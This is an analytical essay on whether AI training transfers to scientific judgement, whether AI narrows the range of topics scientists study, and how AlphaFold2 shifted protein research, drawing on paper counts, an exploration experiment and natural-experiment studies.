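Training on checkable answers seems to help less with tasks that need judgment, such as deciding which diet deserves a trial. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained on chat requests, with another model grading the replies, improved in mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics. When an automatic checker did the grading, however, gains on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever the training questions were. A nutrition laboratory might therefore do better to pay for a good grader than to wait for models with more mathematics training, despite the risk of reward hacking.

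Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, tested models on scientific argument. One task was to classify a sentence from an author's reply to a reviewer as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, was right 49.5% of the time, and a model with 3 billion parameters did better after training on such tasks. But the small model had been trained with the labels used in the test, while o3 was given no examples. o3 was also right 96% of the time when recognizing scientific claims. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reasoning skill does not carry over to scientific argument, and current models are much stronger than o3.

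Training on laboratory results can also produce skills that carry over. *PertMind* (2026) describes a model that learned by reinforcement from measurements of how cells respond when researchers disturb them. The model also improved at related tasks it had not been trained on, such as choosing candidates for a laboratory screen, and kept most of its general abilities. Matching the topics of training questions to what biologists study seems to matter less. In *BioAlchemy* (2026), training on matched questions gave an average score of 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for training on another science collection, a difference not much larger than the margins of error.

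### How a good result can stop the search

Even if AI helped equally in every field, researchers would still have to choose what to study, and information about a fairly good option can lead them to miss a better one. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when everyone acts sensibly.

In one version of the model, five researchers each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. After the first round, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth. Researchers who pick the same project each earn its full value.

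With no information at the start, the researchers spread out and try all five projects. Each researcher earns an average of 3.6 in the first round and 11.0 in the second, when everyone moves to the best project found, for a total of 14.6. If everyone instead knows from the start that one project is worth 6, a researcher who chooses it in both rounds earns 12. One who tries an unknown project first earns an average of 3.6 in that round and then has a 20% chance of moving to a project worth 15 instead of 6, for an average total of 11.4. So nobody explores, everyone earns 12 instead of 14.6, and the chance of finding a project worth 15 falls from 67% to zero.

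The problem is that the explorer alone bears the loss from exploring, while everybody uses the information. The explorer loses 2.4 in the first round and has an expected gain of 1.8 in the second. The other four researchers would also gain 1.8 each, but the explorer gets nothing for that.

The team tested the idea in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students, who played an online game for money. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In one version, these gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds, the players saw one mountain's gem before they started. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from rounds in which they saw nothing.

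| Gem shown at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Share of unknown mountains explored | Chance of finding a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz | +1.5 | +4.6 | −2.0 |
| Ruby | −3.1 | −38.6 | −56.3 |
| Diamond | +44.5 | −81.3 | −1.5 |

None of the changes for topaz was statistically significant. Seeing a ruby greatly reduced discovery but lowered the players' earnings by only about 5%, because a ruby was still worth having and the game ended after two rounds. A scientific discovery can be useful for decades, so missing one could cause a much larger loss.

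Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by 24.5 points, though the evidence for this was weak. When only the first player earned anything, the effect disappeared.

Genetics provides evidence from real research. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, and the gene APOA1. The link attracted further work, and scientists did not identify the true cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, a hereditary bowel disease, found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and discovered its gene in 1991.

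Hoelzemann and colleagues then compared 4,760 diseases by the best genetic lead that scientists had found by 2000. Diseases with a medium lead were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and took 1.7 years longer to reach one. The paper's abstract gives the gap in likelihood as 16 points, which is close to the result for diseases that few scientists studied.

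The delay also appeared among diseases for which scientists had found a strong gene by 2019, so it is less likely to be explained entirely by diseases with a medium lead having no better gene to find. To estimate the causal effect, the team relied on scientists' tendency to study genes shared with mice first, because experiments on mice are cheaper. This method gives a drop of 60 points, but its comparison group includes diseases that had already had their breakthrough by 2000, so the figure overstates the harm of a medium lead compared with a weak one. The scores used to rank leads also rise with the number of supporting publications, so they partly measure attention.

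Neither the game nor the genetic data tested AI. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that a model trained on uneven data might send researchers back to familiar genes, while broad predictions such as AlphaFold's could draw them to neglected ones.

### From small experiments to frontier systems

Most of the models trained in these experiments have between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the systems scientists now use. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much larger one, the trillion-parameter open model Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers scientific computing and data science among other subjects. It also completed five of 20 software projects that were far longer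 than any of its training tasks, up from one.

When the team compared the model's work before and after training, they found better working habits rather than new knowledge. The model was more likely to meet every requirement, test its work properly and avoid breaking things that already worked. These habits would also help a nutritionist who needs reliable statistical code. Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier finding that training on office work, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%.

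All three work at Surge AI, the company whose tasks they used, so they had an interest in a good result. They report a single training run, and none of the six benchmarks involves laboratory work. Their experiment is good evidence that working habits can carry over between computer tasks in a very large model, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose better experiments.

Frontier systems could transfer skills more widely than small models because they have more knowledge of every field and can apply a good habit in more places. They could also gain less from further training in mathematics and code, because they have already had so much of it. The small experiments mostly measure the effect of the first few thousand problems on a model with little such training. A developer deciding what to train on next needs to know what more mathematics would add to a model already very good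 at it. It could find out by giving copies of one frontier model equal amounts of training in different fields and testing them all on laboratory science. Outside researchers cannot run this test on closed models.

The streetlight experiment is limited in a different way, because its players knew the odds of finding each gem, while scientists rarely know whether a better option exists. The effect also depends on explorers bearing the loss when they gather information that benefits others. A company that runs a thousand research agents receives everything they find, so it could benefit from sending some of them to unpromising places. Whether it would do so depends on how it rewards the agents and on whether copies of one model, left to choose for themselves, would all pick the same option.

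## Does AI narrow what scientists study? Evidence from counts of papers

If thousands of scientists use similar AI tools, they may ask similar questions. Messeri and Crockett (2024) call the result a scientific *monoculture* in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. A farmer who plants a single crop works more efficiently, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Messeri and Crockett argue that science likewise becomes more vulnerable to error when one way of working displaces the rest.

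A *monoculture of knowing* forms when scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI, which are usually quantitative. Something similar happened when online studies became popular in social science, and researchers began to rely more on self-reports and less on observing behaviour. In frailty nutrition, AI could make it much easier to search health records for links between diet and falls. Nutritionists might then neglect the possibility that people eat badly because they eat alone, since health records seldom include whether someone eats alone. A *monoculture of knowers* forms when tools that reflect their developers' outlook take over work from scientists with varied backgrounds. Messeri and Crockett add that scientists may not notice the narrowing because there are so many new results.

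### Finding the papers that used AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) looked for narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out mathematics and computer science, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

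The team trained a small language model, BERT, to recognize AI use from a paper's title and abstract. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The team then used the model to find other journals and conferences that mostly published AI papers, and retrained it on their papers. The model labelled 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three experts on each, and almost always agreed with one another. The model had an F1 score of 0.875 when compared with their verdicts. This score combines the share of its AI labels that were right with the share of AI papers it found, and a perfect score is 1. In one geology paper, the model mistook "deep" uncertainty for deep learning.

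Abstracts also often fail to mention that a paper used AI. *When AI Meets Science* reports a check of about 348,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE, which found AI methods in 2.1% of the abstracts and 7.6% of the full texts. Hao and colleagues' comparison group therefore probably includes many papers that used AI without mentioning it in the abstract, while their AI group consists mostly of papers that promoted their use of AI.

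### Measuring the spread of topics

Another language model turned each paper into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, so that papers on related subjects lie close together. Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, calculated their average position and recorded the distance from there to the farthest paper. They called this distance the *knowledge extent*:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

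where pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. They drew 1,000 such samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers, always of the same size, so that neither group would look broader just because it was larger. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The contraction appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The paper's abstract describes this as a 4.63% shrinkage in the "collective volume of scientific topics", but the measure is the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper, not a count of topics. A single paper can therefore change it greatly. If 999 papers lie within 10 units of the centre and one lies 20 units away, the knowledge extent is 20, and removing that one paper at least halves it. Entropy, which falls as papers bunch together, is harder to distort in this way. It was also lower for AI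 papers in all six sciences, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

The team also measured *follow-on engagement*, the share of pairs of papers citing the same work in which one paper cites the other. Ten papers that cite an earlier one form 45 pairs, so if citations link nine of those pairs, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which in this example would mean about seven linked pairs instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on each other's work.

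Papers that cite the same AI paper may cite each other less because their subjects are more varied. They covered a 3.46% wider range than papers citing a non-AI paper. A new method for analysing images, for example, might attract citations from a cancer specialist and a geologist, who have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues also suspect duplicated work, because the most similar pairs of papers did not cite each other. But their sample had about ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, so the most similar pairs were likely to be unlinked anyway.

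### Gains for the scientists who use AI

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Physicists who used AI averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who did not, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

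Much of this gap probably arises because prolific scientists are more likely to be counted as AI users. A single AI paper was enough to count, and they have more chances to write one. If each paper has a 2% chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers has a 10% chance of being counted, and one with 50 papers has a 64% chance.

Hao and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing scientists who took up AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar records until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users had published 9.61% more papers and received 24.45% more citations. These gains are far smaller than the headline figures, and they may still partly reflect other differences between the groups, such as better-funded laboratories.

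More papers may not mean more knowledge. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) questions whether the measures that rise with AI use capture the social value of research. Some of the extra papers are unsound. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI papers, compared with 0.44 of every 1,000 others, according to *When AI Meets Science*.

### Narrower than what?

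The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, so it cannot show that science as a whole became narrower when AI arrived. Suppose 100 geologists each publish one paper a year, all on different topics. If AI makes another 50 papers possible, all about earthquakes, geologists still study everything they studied before. If 50 of the original geologists instead switch to studying earthquakes with AI, about half the topics lose their only researcher. In both cases, the AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than the other papers.

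The comparison of similar scientists suggests some switching. AI users published only about 10% more than their peers. If more than about 9% of their papers used AI, some of those papers must have replaced ones without AI, though the topics may have stayed the same.

Papers may also lie close together on the map because they share a method and its vocabulary, such as "neural network". Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the contraction is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues made such a comparison for citations, using nanotechnology, and found that nanotechnology's citation advantage eventually disappeared while AI's lasted.

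It is also unclear how much harm narrowing does. Across 252 subfields, the team found almost no relation between knowledge extent and either citations or *disruption*, a measure of how far papers open new directions. They conclude that breadth does not hold a subfield back, but this result is also no evidence that breadth helps. The streetlight experiment is a better reason to worry, because players who gathered around a fairly good option often missed the best one.

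### Data, funding and the choice of topics

Hao and colleagues sorted the papers into topics and looked for features that went with heavy use of AI.

| Feature of a topic | Correlation with AI's share of its papers |
|---|---|
| Abundance of data | 0.24 (1980–2014), 0.36 (2015–2022), 0.43 (since 2023) |
| Funding priority for AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 in every period |
| Citations and disruption of non-AI papers | Between −0.1 and 0.1 in every period |

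Scientists used AI more in topics with more data, and the link grew stronger over time. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics. The measure of data is also crude, because it counts how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in titles and abstracts. Papers that use AI probably contain those words more often, which would inflate the correlation.

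Hao and colleagues used 31.1 million grant acknowledgements to calculate how likely AI papers on each topic were to have a grant, compared with the average. This likelihood hardly correlated with how much scientists used AI on the topic. The team infers that policymakers' choices do not obviously affect where scientists adopt AI.

That inference is too strong, because funders can influence where AI is used by paying for data. An acknowledgement does not show how large a grant was, and an AI paper may not acknowledge the funder who paid for its dataset twenty years earlier. Earth science has a larger share of AI papers than the life or physical sciences, and Stanford HAI notes that the field's datasets come entirely from government and academic sources. If public bodies create the data and the data attract AI research, funding matters a great deal, but with a delay that this test would not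 detect.

The amount of data available explains only part of the contraction. When Hao and colleagues compared topics with similar amounts of data, AI papers still covered a narrower range than other papers. The team wants AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data. This would open up neglected topics, but scientists might still concentrate on the same few questions within each one.

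### AI's share of papers by field

Stanford HAI counts papers related to AI as a share of all papers in a field. *When AI Meets Science* counts papers that use AI as a method, as a share of papers that report any method, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

| Field | AI's share of papers | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 8.8% | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Life sciences | 6.5% | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
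| Physical sciences, including mathematics | 5.8% | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Computer science | 23.5% | 2024 | *When AI Meets Science* |
| Neuroscience | 10% | 2024 | *When AI Meets Science* |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 2024 | *When AI Meets Science* |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 2024 | *When AI Meets Science* |

Earth science had the fewest tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, so the fields that benchmarks cover best are not always the ones where scientists use AI most.

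Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, which is far ahead of the other fields in the table, and mathematics, where the bottleneck formula predicts some of the largest speed-ups. *When AI Meets Science* partly makes up for this by covering 227 million works in 46 fields, including both. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. The difference was smaller in computer science. In mathematics, AI use grew more slowly than in almost any other field up to 2024, but that is weak evidence about the systems that followed.

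### Who learns to use it

A field can have plenty of data and still lack people who know how to use AI. Gao and Wang examined this in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023), using 74.6 million papers from 1960 to 2019. To estimate how much each field could gain, they extracted verb-noun pairs from paper titles and looked for the same pairs in the titles of AI papers and patents. For example, if AI papers often mention "detect object", a field whose researchers detect objects should benefit.

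By this measure, disciplines differed much less in their potential to benefit from AI than in how much they used it. That potential varied more within disciplines. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), AI was four times as likely to affect tasks in the study of biological systems as tasks in horticulture or food science. This looks discouraging for frailty nutrition, but the data end before ChatGPT, and chatbots that can read old trials have abilities that the AI in 2019 papers lacked.

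Gao and Wang then searched 4.2 million university course syllabuses for AI research. Outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, AI teaching had a correlation of 0.49 with AI use and 0.26 with potential benefit. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and they conclude that the supply of AI training does not match the need for it. The evidence is only suggestive, because they compared at most 16 disciplines, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably.

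Fields that moved from low to high benefit tended to have more AI teaching and more collaboration with computer scientists. Universities and funders can support both, although some fields may have started teaching AI because their researchers were already using it.

### Stronger AI and the monoculture argument

Most of the AI in the papers Hao and colleagues studied is old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates electronic computers. Papers published since 2023 show the same contraction, but the team treats this result as preliminary.

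Stronger AI could instead widen what scientists study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between known results. In these models, weak or moderate AI keeps scientists on familiar topics by making those topics easier to study, but sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel work. AlphaFold may be an early example, since Hill and Stein found that it drew researchers towards less-studied proteins.

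Tests of newer tools have not shown such a reversal in general. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), agents that started from the same papers produced plausible ideas but did not substantially widen the range of research. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), which included a task of inventing hypotheses, average quality rose and ideas became more alike as more of the group used AI. Diversity fell less when people and AI both contributed than when people simply copied the AI's work.

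*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are more novel as well as more cited. This result and that of Hao and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to conflict. If 100 laboratories each apply a neural network to a different disease for the first time, every paper contains a new combination of method and disease, but the 100 papers closely resemble one another.

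The counts support the first part of Messeri and Crockett's argument, that AI research clusters and favours questions with plenty of data. They do not show that it has displaced other research. By Stanford HAI's count, about 93% of natural science papers in 2025 had nothing to do with AI, so AI research is too small a share of science to be a monoculture. That could change quickly, because the number of AI papers would double in three years at its latest growth rate.

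Evidence for a monoculture of knowers is more indirect. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams, which could mean fewer newcomers with different ideas. Gao and Wang found that disciplines with more women or Black scientists tended to benefit less from AI. Neither finding shows that AI tools have replaced anyone's point of view. Publication records also cannot show whether scientists overestimate how widely they are searching. Researchers could test that by asking scientists to list the most important open questions in their field and then checking how many their AI tools could help answer.

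## What AlphaFold did to the direction of protein research

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. They have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank since the early 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. Hill and Stein count about 130,000 different structures, which would have cost $13 billion at $100,000 each.

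AI developers could learn from the archive's examples and measure their progress in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures before their release. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the share of amino acids that a group places close enough to their true positions. Winning teams seldom averaged above 40 before 2018. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 that year, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which assessors had long treated as equal to an experiment. Few problems in laboratory science come with decades of data, hidden answers to test predictions against and an automatic score. Protein structure prediction already had all three, so Google DeepMind didn't have to create them.

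AlphaFold2 also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. Biologists have collected hundreds of millions of sequences, so the model can often predict a protein's shape well even when nobody has determined the structure of a similar one.

### Why the release works as a natural experiment

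In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. Few biologists could have planned their research around the release, because the model's accuracy had surprised them only months earlier. By a year after the release, the free database held more than 200 million structures. The predictions added a lot to what biologists knew about proteins with unsolved structures, but little for those already solved.

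Hill and Stein therefore use solved proteins as the comparison group. Suppose biologists publish 1,000 papers a year on solved proteins before the release and 1,100 afterwards, while papers on unsolved proteins rise from 500 to 660. The groups grow by 10% and 32%, and 1.32/1.10 = 1.2, so research on unsolved proteins has risen by 20% relative to research on solved ones. If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, AlphaFold2 caused the difference. The calculation can't show whether biologists did extra work on unsolved proteins or switched to them from solved ones, because either would raise the ratio.

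Equal growth is a strong assumption for such different groups. Before the release, the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the average unsolved one, depending on the counting method. But research on the two groups grew at similar rates from 2017 to 2020, which makes the assumption more believable.

### Biologists who use protein structures

Hill and Stein counted papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that report structures and keeping those on other subjects, such as a protein's function or its role in disease. After the release, papers on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, and the gap reached 35% to 40% by 2024. The rise was 7% to 17% when they treated a protein as solved if biologists had solved even a loosely similar one.

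One of these papers came from a laboratory that studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that fertilization required Bouncer, a protein on the egg, but not how Bouncer recognized sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognize Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

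In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which suggests that it contributed to the shift. However, only about 2% of all the papers cited it. If a 20% rise in papers on unsolved proteins consisted entirely of new work, about one in six of those papers would not exist without AlphaFold2. Far fewer cited it, so either many biologists used predictions without citing them, or something else also contributed.

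A different method gives a similar result. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used a language model to identify 248,191 papers that probably relied on structural information. Among these papers, the share about genes with no solved structure had been falling but recovered after 2021. By 2025 it was 5.2 percentage points higher than if it had followed the trend in other papers about genes. Attention to understudied human genes was also higher than if its earlier decline had continued.

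The shift had not reached early drug research by 2024. Hill and Stein found no significant move towards unsolved proteins in published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. A lack of promising proteins is unlikely to be the reason, because approved drugs target only about 15% of the roughly 4,500 proteins that drugs might be able to affect. Hill and Stein suggest that companies first need to know what an unsolved protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which would make basic biology the next bottleneck. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill says that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not noticeably speed it up.

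### Laboratories that solve structures

Laboratories continued to deposit protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold2's release, even though it could have made much of experimental structural biology unnecessary. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of Hill and Stein's data came from measurements made after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't move much towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

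Predictions are not yet good enough to replace experiments. According to Berkeley Lab, about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions contain very substantial errors. Many proteins also change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein, and an experiment can capture the relevant shape. In a survey from a later draft of Hill and Stein's paper, quoted in the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's critical essay *What Was AlphaFold?*, only 6% of structural biologists usually or always trusted predictions enough to skip an experiment. Habit may also matter, since scientists who have spent years learning a method have reason to keep using it.

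Laboratories used AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape, usually starting from the structure of a similar protein. After AlphaFold's release, they could start from a prediction. By early 2024, more than half of the structures solved by crystallography without a close relative in the archive of known structures began with an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with a close relative.

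Easier experiments could lead laboratories to study more unusual proteins, and Sun and colleagues find signs that they did. They tracked 245,396 structures in the archive and grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% identical. They counted a structure as novel if the archive had contained nothing from its group a year earlier. The novel share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold2 and then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier decline had continued. That projected decline accounts for 4.2 points of the gap (1.2 points a year for three and a half years), so the result depends on assuming that the share would have kept falling at the same pace.

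The decline stopped among proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence but not among the rest, which is good evidence that the model helped stop it. Papers that cited AlphaFold also covered 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers, but scientists who already wanted to study novel proteins had more reason to use it. Sun and colleagues can't fully rule out other causes, such as the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic or the arrival of other protein models.

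Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about structure laboratories. They measured each protein's coverage, which is the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicted confidently. A protein with confident predictions for 400 of its 500 amino acids, for example, has 80% coverage. They then compared deposits from 2017 to 2025 across 530,495 proteins with different coverage.

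| Kind of deposit | Estimated change for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no coverage |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already in the archive | +64% |
| New shapes of proteins already in the archive | +41% |
| First structure from a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Folds unlike any in the archive | −62% |

Because very few proteins have no coverage and the average is 87%, it is more realistic to compare the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter. This comparison gives increases of 14% in all structures and 21% in further structures of known proteins. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and greater coverage shifted the first structures that were still produced towards proteins similar to ones already solved. Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold2 deepened knowledge of familiar proteins more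 than it widened the range of proteins in the archive.

The evidence for a move away from unfamiliar proteins is weaker than the evidence for more work on familiar ones. When the economists Mohnen and Gans repeated the analysis as if AlphaFold2 had come out in 2016, they also found a significant fall in first structures. Part of the decline had therefore begun before the real release, probably because laboratories were running out of easy targets. AlphaFold2 also does better on proteins with many known relatives, which biologists may have favoured anyway. Mohnen and Gans adjusted for seven characteristics, including a protein's length and the number of existing papers about it, but other differences could remain.

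The 41% increase is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that total deposits hardly changed. If deposits on well-covered proteins rose by 10% and those on poorly covered ones fell by 22%, the ratio between them would rise by 41% (1.10/0.78), while the total might barely change.

Mohnen and Gans are harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues, who find more novelty than expected among the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well. Their different definitions of novelty may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a laboratory solves a protein that is 60% identical to one in the archive. Sun and colleagues would normally count it as novel because it falls below their 70% threshold. Mohnen and Gans group proteins at 50% identity, so they would usually place it in a family that biologists had already solved. If AlphaFold2 led laboratories from familiar proteins to related ones, both results could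 be right. However, Sun and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds, so the difference in definitions can't be the whole explanation.

The two teams also study different sets of proteins. Mohnen and Gans include only proteins that were in a curated database before 2017, while Sun and colleagues draw much more broadly on the archive. Laboratories may have found their novel targets among proteins outside that database. Applying both definitions of novelty to the same proteins would show how much of the disagreement remains.

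### Adopters, clinical research and patents

*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compares scientists who built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists and with scientists who built on other leading methods, some of which also used AI. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson work at the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, and Google DeepMind supported the study.

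Scientists who built on AlphaFold2 deposited experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, and their structures were less like those already in the archive. This doesn't mean that AlphaFold2 raised total output by nearly half, because highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, according to research by Yu that Hill and Stein cite. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists with similar records, but they acknowledge that differences in resources or priorities could still explain part of the gap. They also identified adopters by citations, which probably overstates how many relied on the tool.

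The results for applied research are mixed:

| Outcome | Result for AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|
| Citations from clinical articles | About twice as likely for papers linked to AlphaFold2, but no significant increase for the researchers or laboratories that built on it |
| Citations from patents | 23% to 34% more likely, similar to other leading methods |
| Disease-related papers | No more common among papers linked to AlphaFold2, but researchers who built on it were 9.3% more likely to publish them |

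The patent result is weak evidence about AI in particular, because inventors also favoured research that used other new methods. The clinical result rests on few cases. By March 2025, the team had found only 267 clinical publications directly linked to AlphaFold2, out of nearly 41,000 papers that cited its main publications.

These results are consistent with the lack of change in early drug research. A patent can cite AlphaFold2 research on a protein that drug companies have studied for decades, but Hill and Stein looked for a shift towards proteins without earlier structures. AlphaFold2 may therefore have helped applied scientists with familiar targets before it led them to new ones.

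### Why other AI research looks narrower

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but AlphaFold2 seems to have led biologists who use protein structures to study a wider range. There are several possible reasons for this difference.

AlphaFold2 supplied information where biologists had little, while many other AI methods need plenty of data before they are useful. Sun and colleagues explain why this matters with a model of how scientists choose between familiar and remote projects. Suppose a familiar protein has a 60% chance of success and is worth 10 points, while a remote one has a 10% chance and is worth 40. The expected values are 6 and 4, so a scientist chooses the familiar protein if both require the same resources. If AI raises the chances to 66% and 20%, the expected values become 6.6 and 8, and the scientist switches to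 the remote protein. If it raises them to 90% and 11%, they become 9 and 4.4, and the familiar protein is even more attractive than before.

In this model, the direction of research depends on where AI most improves the chances of success, rather than on its average accuracy. Sun and colleagues contrast AlphaFold2 with the older X-ray technique that starts from a similar known structure. That technique helps most with proteins that have close relatives in the archive, so it gives laboratories a reason to keep choosing such proteins.

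This explanation fits biologists who use protein structures better than it fits laboratories that solve them. A free prediction helps a biologist investigate what a protein does before its structure has been solved, but it also reduces the value of being the first to solve it, which Mohnen and Gans call *information substitution*. This difference could explain why Hill and Stein find wider interest in protein function while Mohnen and Gans find structure laboratories concentrating on familiar proteins.

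Research can widen within one field while narrowing across fields. Suppose that 20 of 100 biologists study protein structure, covering 20 proteins between them, and the other 80 study subjects from cell movement to animal behaviour. If 30 of the 80 switch to AlphaFold2 projects on 30 new proteins, the number of proteins studied rises to 50, but other subjects lose 30 researchers. Sun and colleagues' data contain a hint of such movement. The share of gene papers that used structural information rose by 0.10 percentage points per year before the release and 0.46 per year after it. Researchers may have added structural information to work they would have done anyway, so the growth doesn't prove that anyone changed subject. Hao and colleagues also found narrowing within most subfields, so movement between fields can't explain all of it.

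Differences in measurement probably matter too. If 50 papers use AlphaFold2 to study 50 neglected proteins, a count of proteins shows a large expansion, but the papers' shared method could still place them close together on Hao and colleagues' map of topics.

The way papers are classified could even make an expansion look like a contraction. A biologist who looks up one predicted structure may not mention AI in the abstract, so Hao and colleagues would count the paper as non-AI research. If AlphaFold2 led many of these biologists to new proteins, the non-AI papers would become broader and the AI papers would look narrower by comparison. This could affect only the most recent papers in biology and medicine, so it can't explain the result in physics or geology.

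The best test would apply both measures to the same papers. Researchers could plot papers about solved and unsolved proteins on the topic map, then compare those that cite AlphaFold with similar papers that don't. If the AlphaFold papers covered more proteins but a smaller area of the map, the conflict would be largely due to the difference in measures. If they also covered a larger area, the kind of AI would be the more likely explanation.

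### The data that later models will need

The protein structures that laboratories solve today can train later AI models, so a change in what laboratories study could affect what those models can predict. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little reason to take this into account. Suppose a structure from an unfamiliar family is worth 10 to the laboratory that solves it and 6 to the developers and users of later models, while another structure of a familiar protein is worth 12 to the laboratory and 1 to the others. The laboratory chooses the familiar protein, even though the unfamiliar one has a higher total value (16 compared with 13). If a funder paid the laboratory half of each structure's value to others, the laboratory would switch, because the unfamiliar protein would then be worth 13 to it and the familiar one 12.5.

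Nobody has measured these values for real proteins. Mohnen and Gans show which kinds of structure became more or less common, but they don't test whether later models performed worse as a result. Some of the additional data is also the kind that newer systems need. AlphaFold3, for example, predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, and structures with biologically relevant molecules attached rose by 22% for fully covered proteins.

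### How far the case extends

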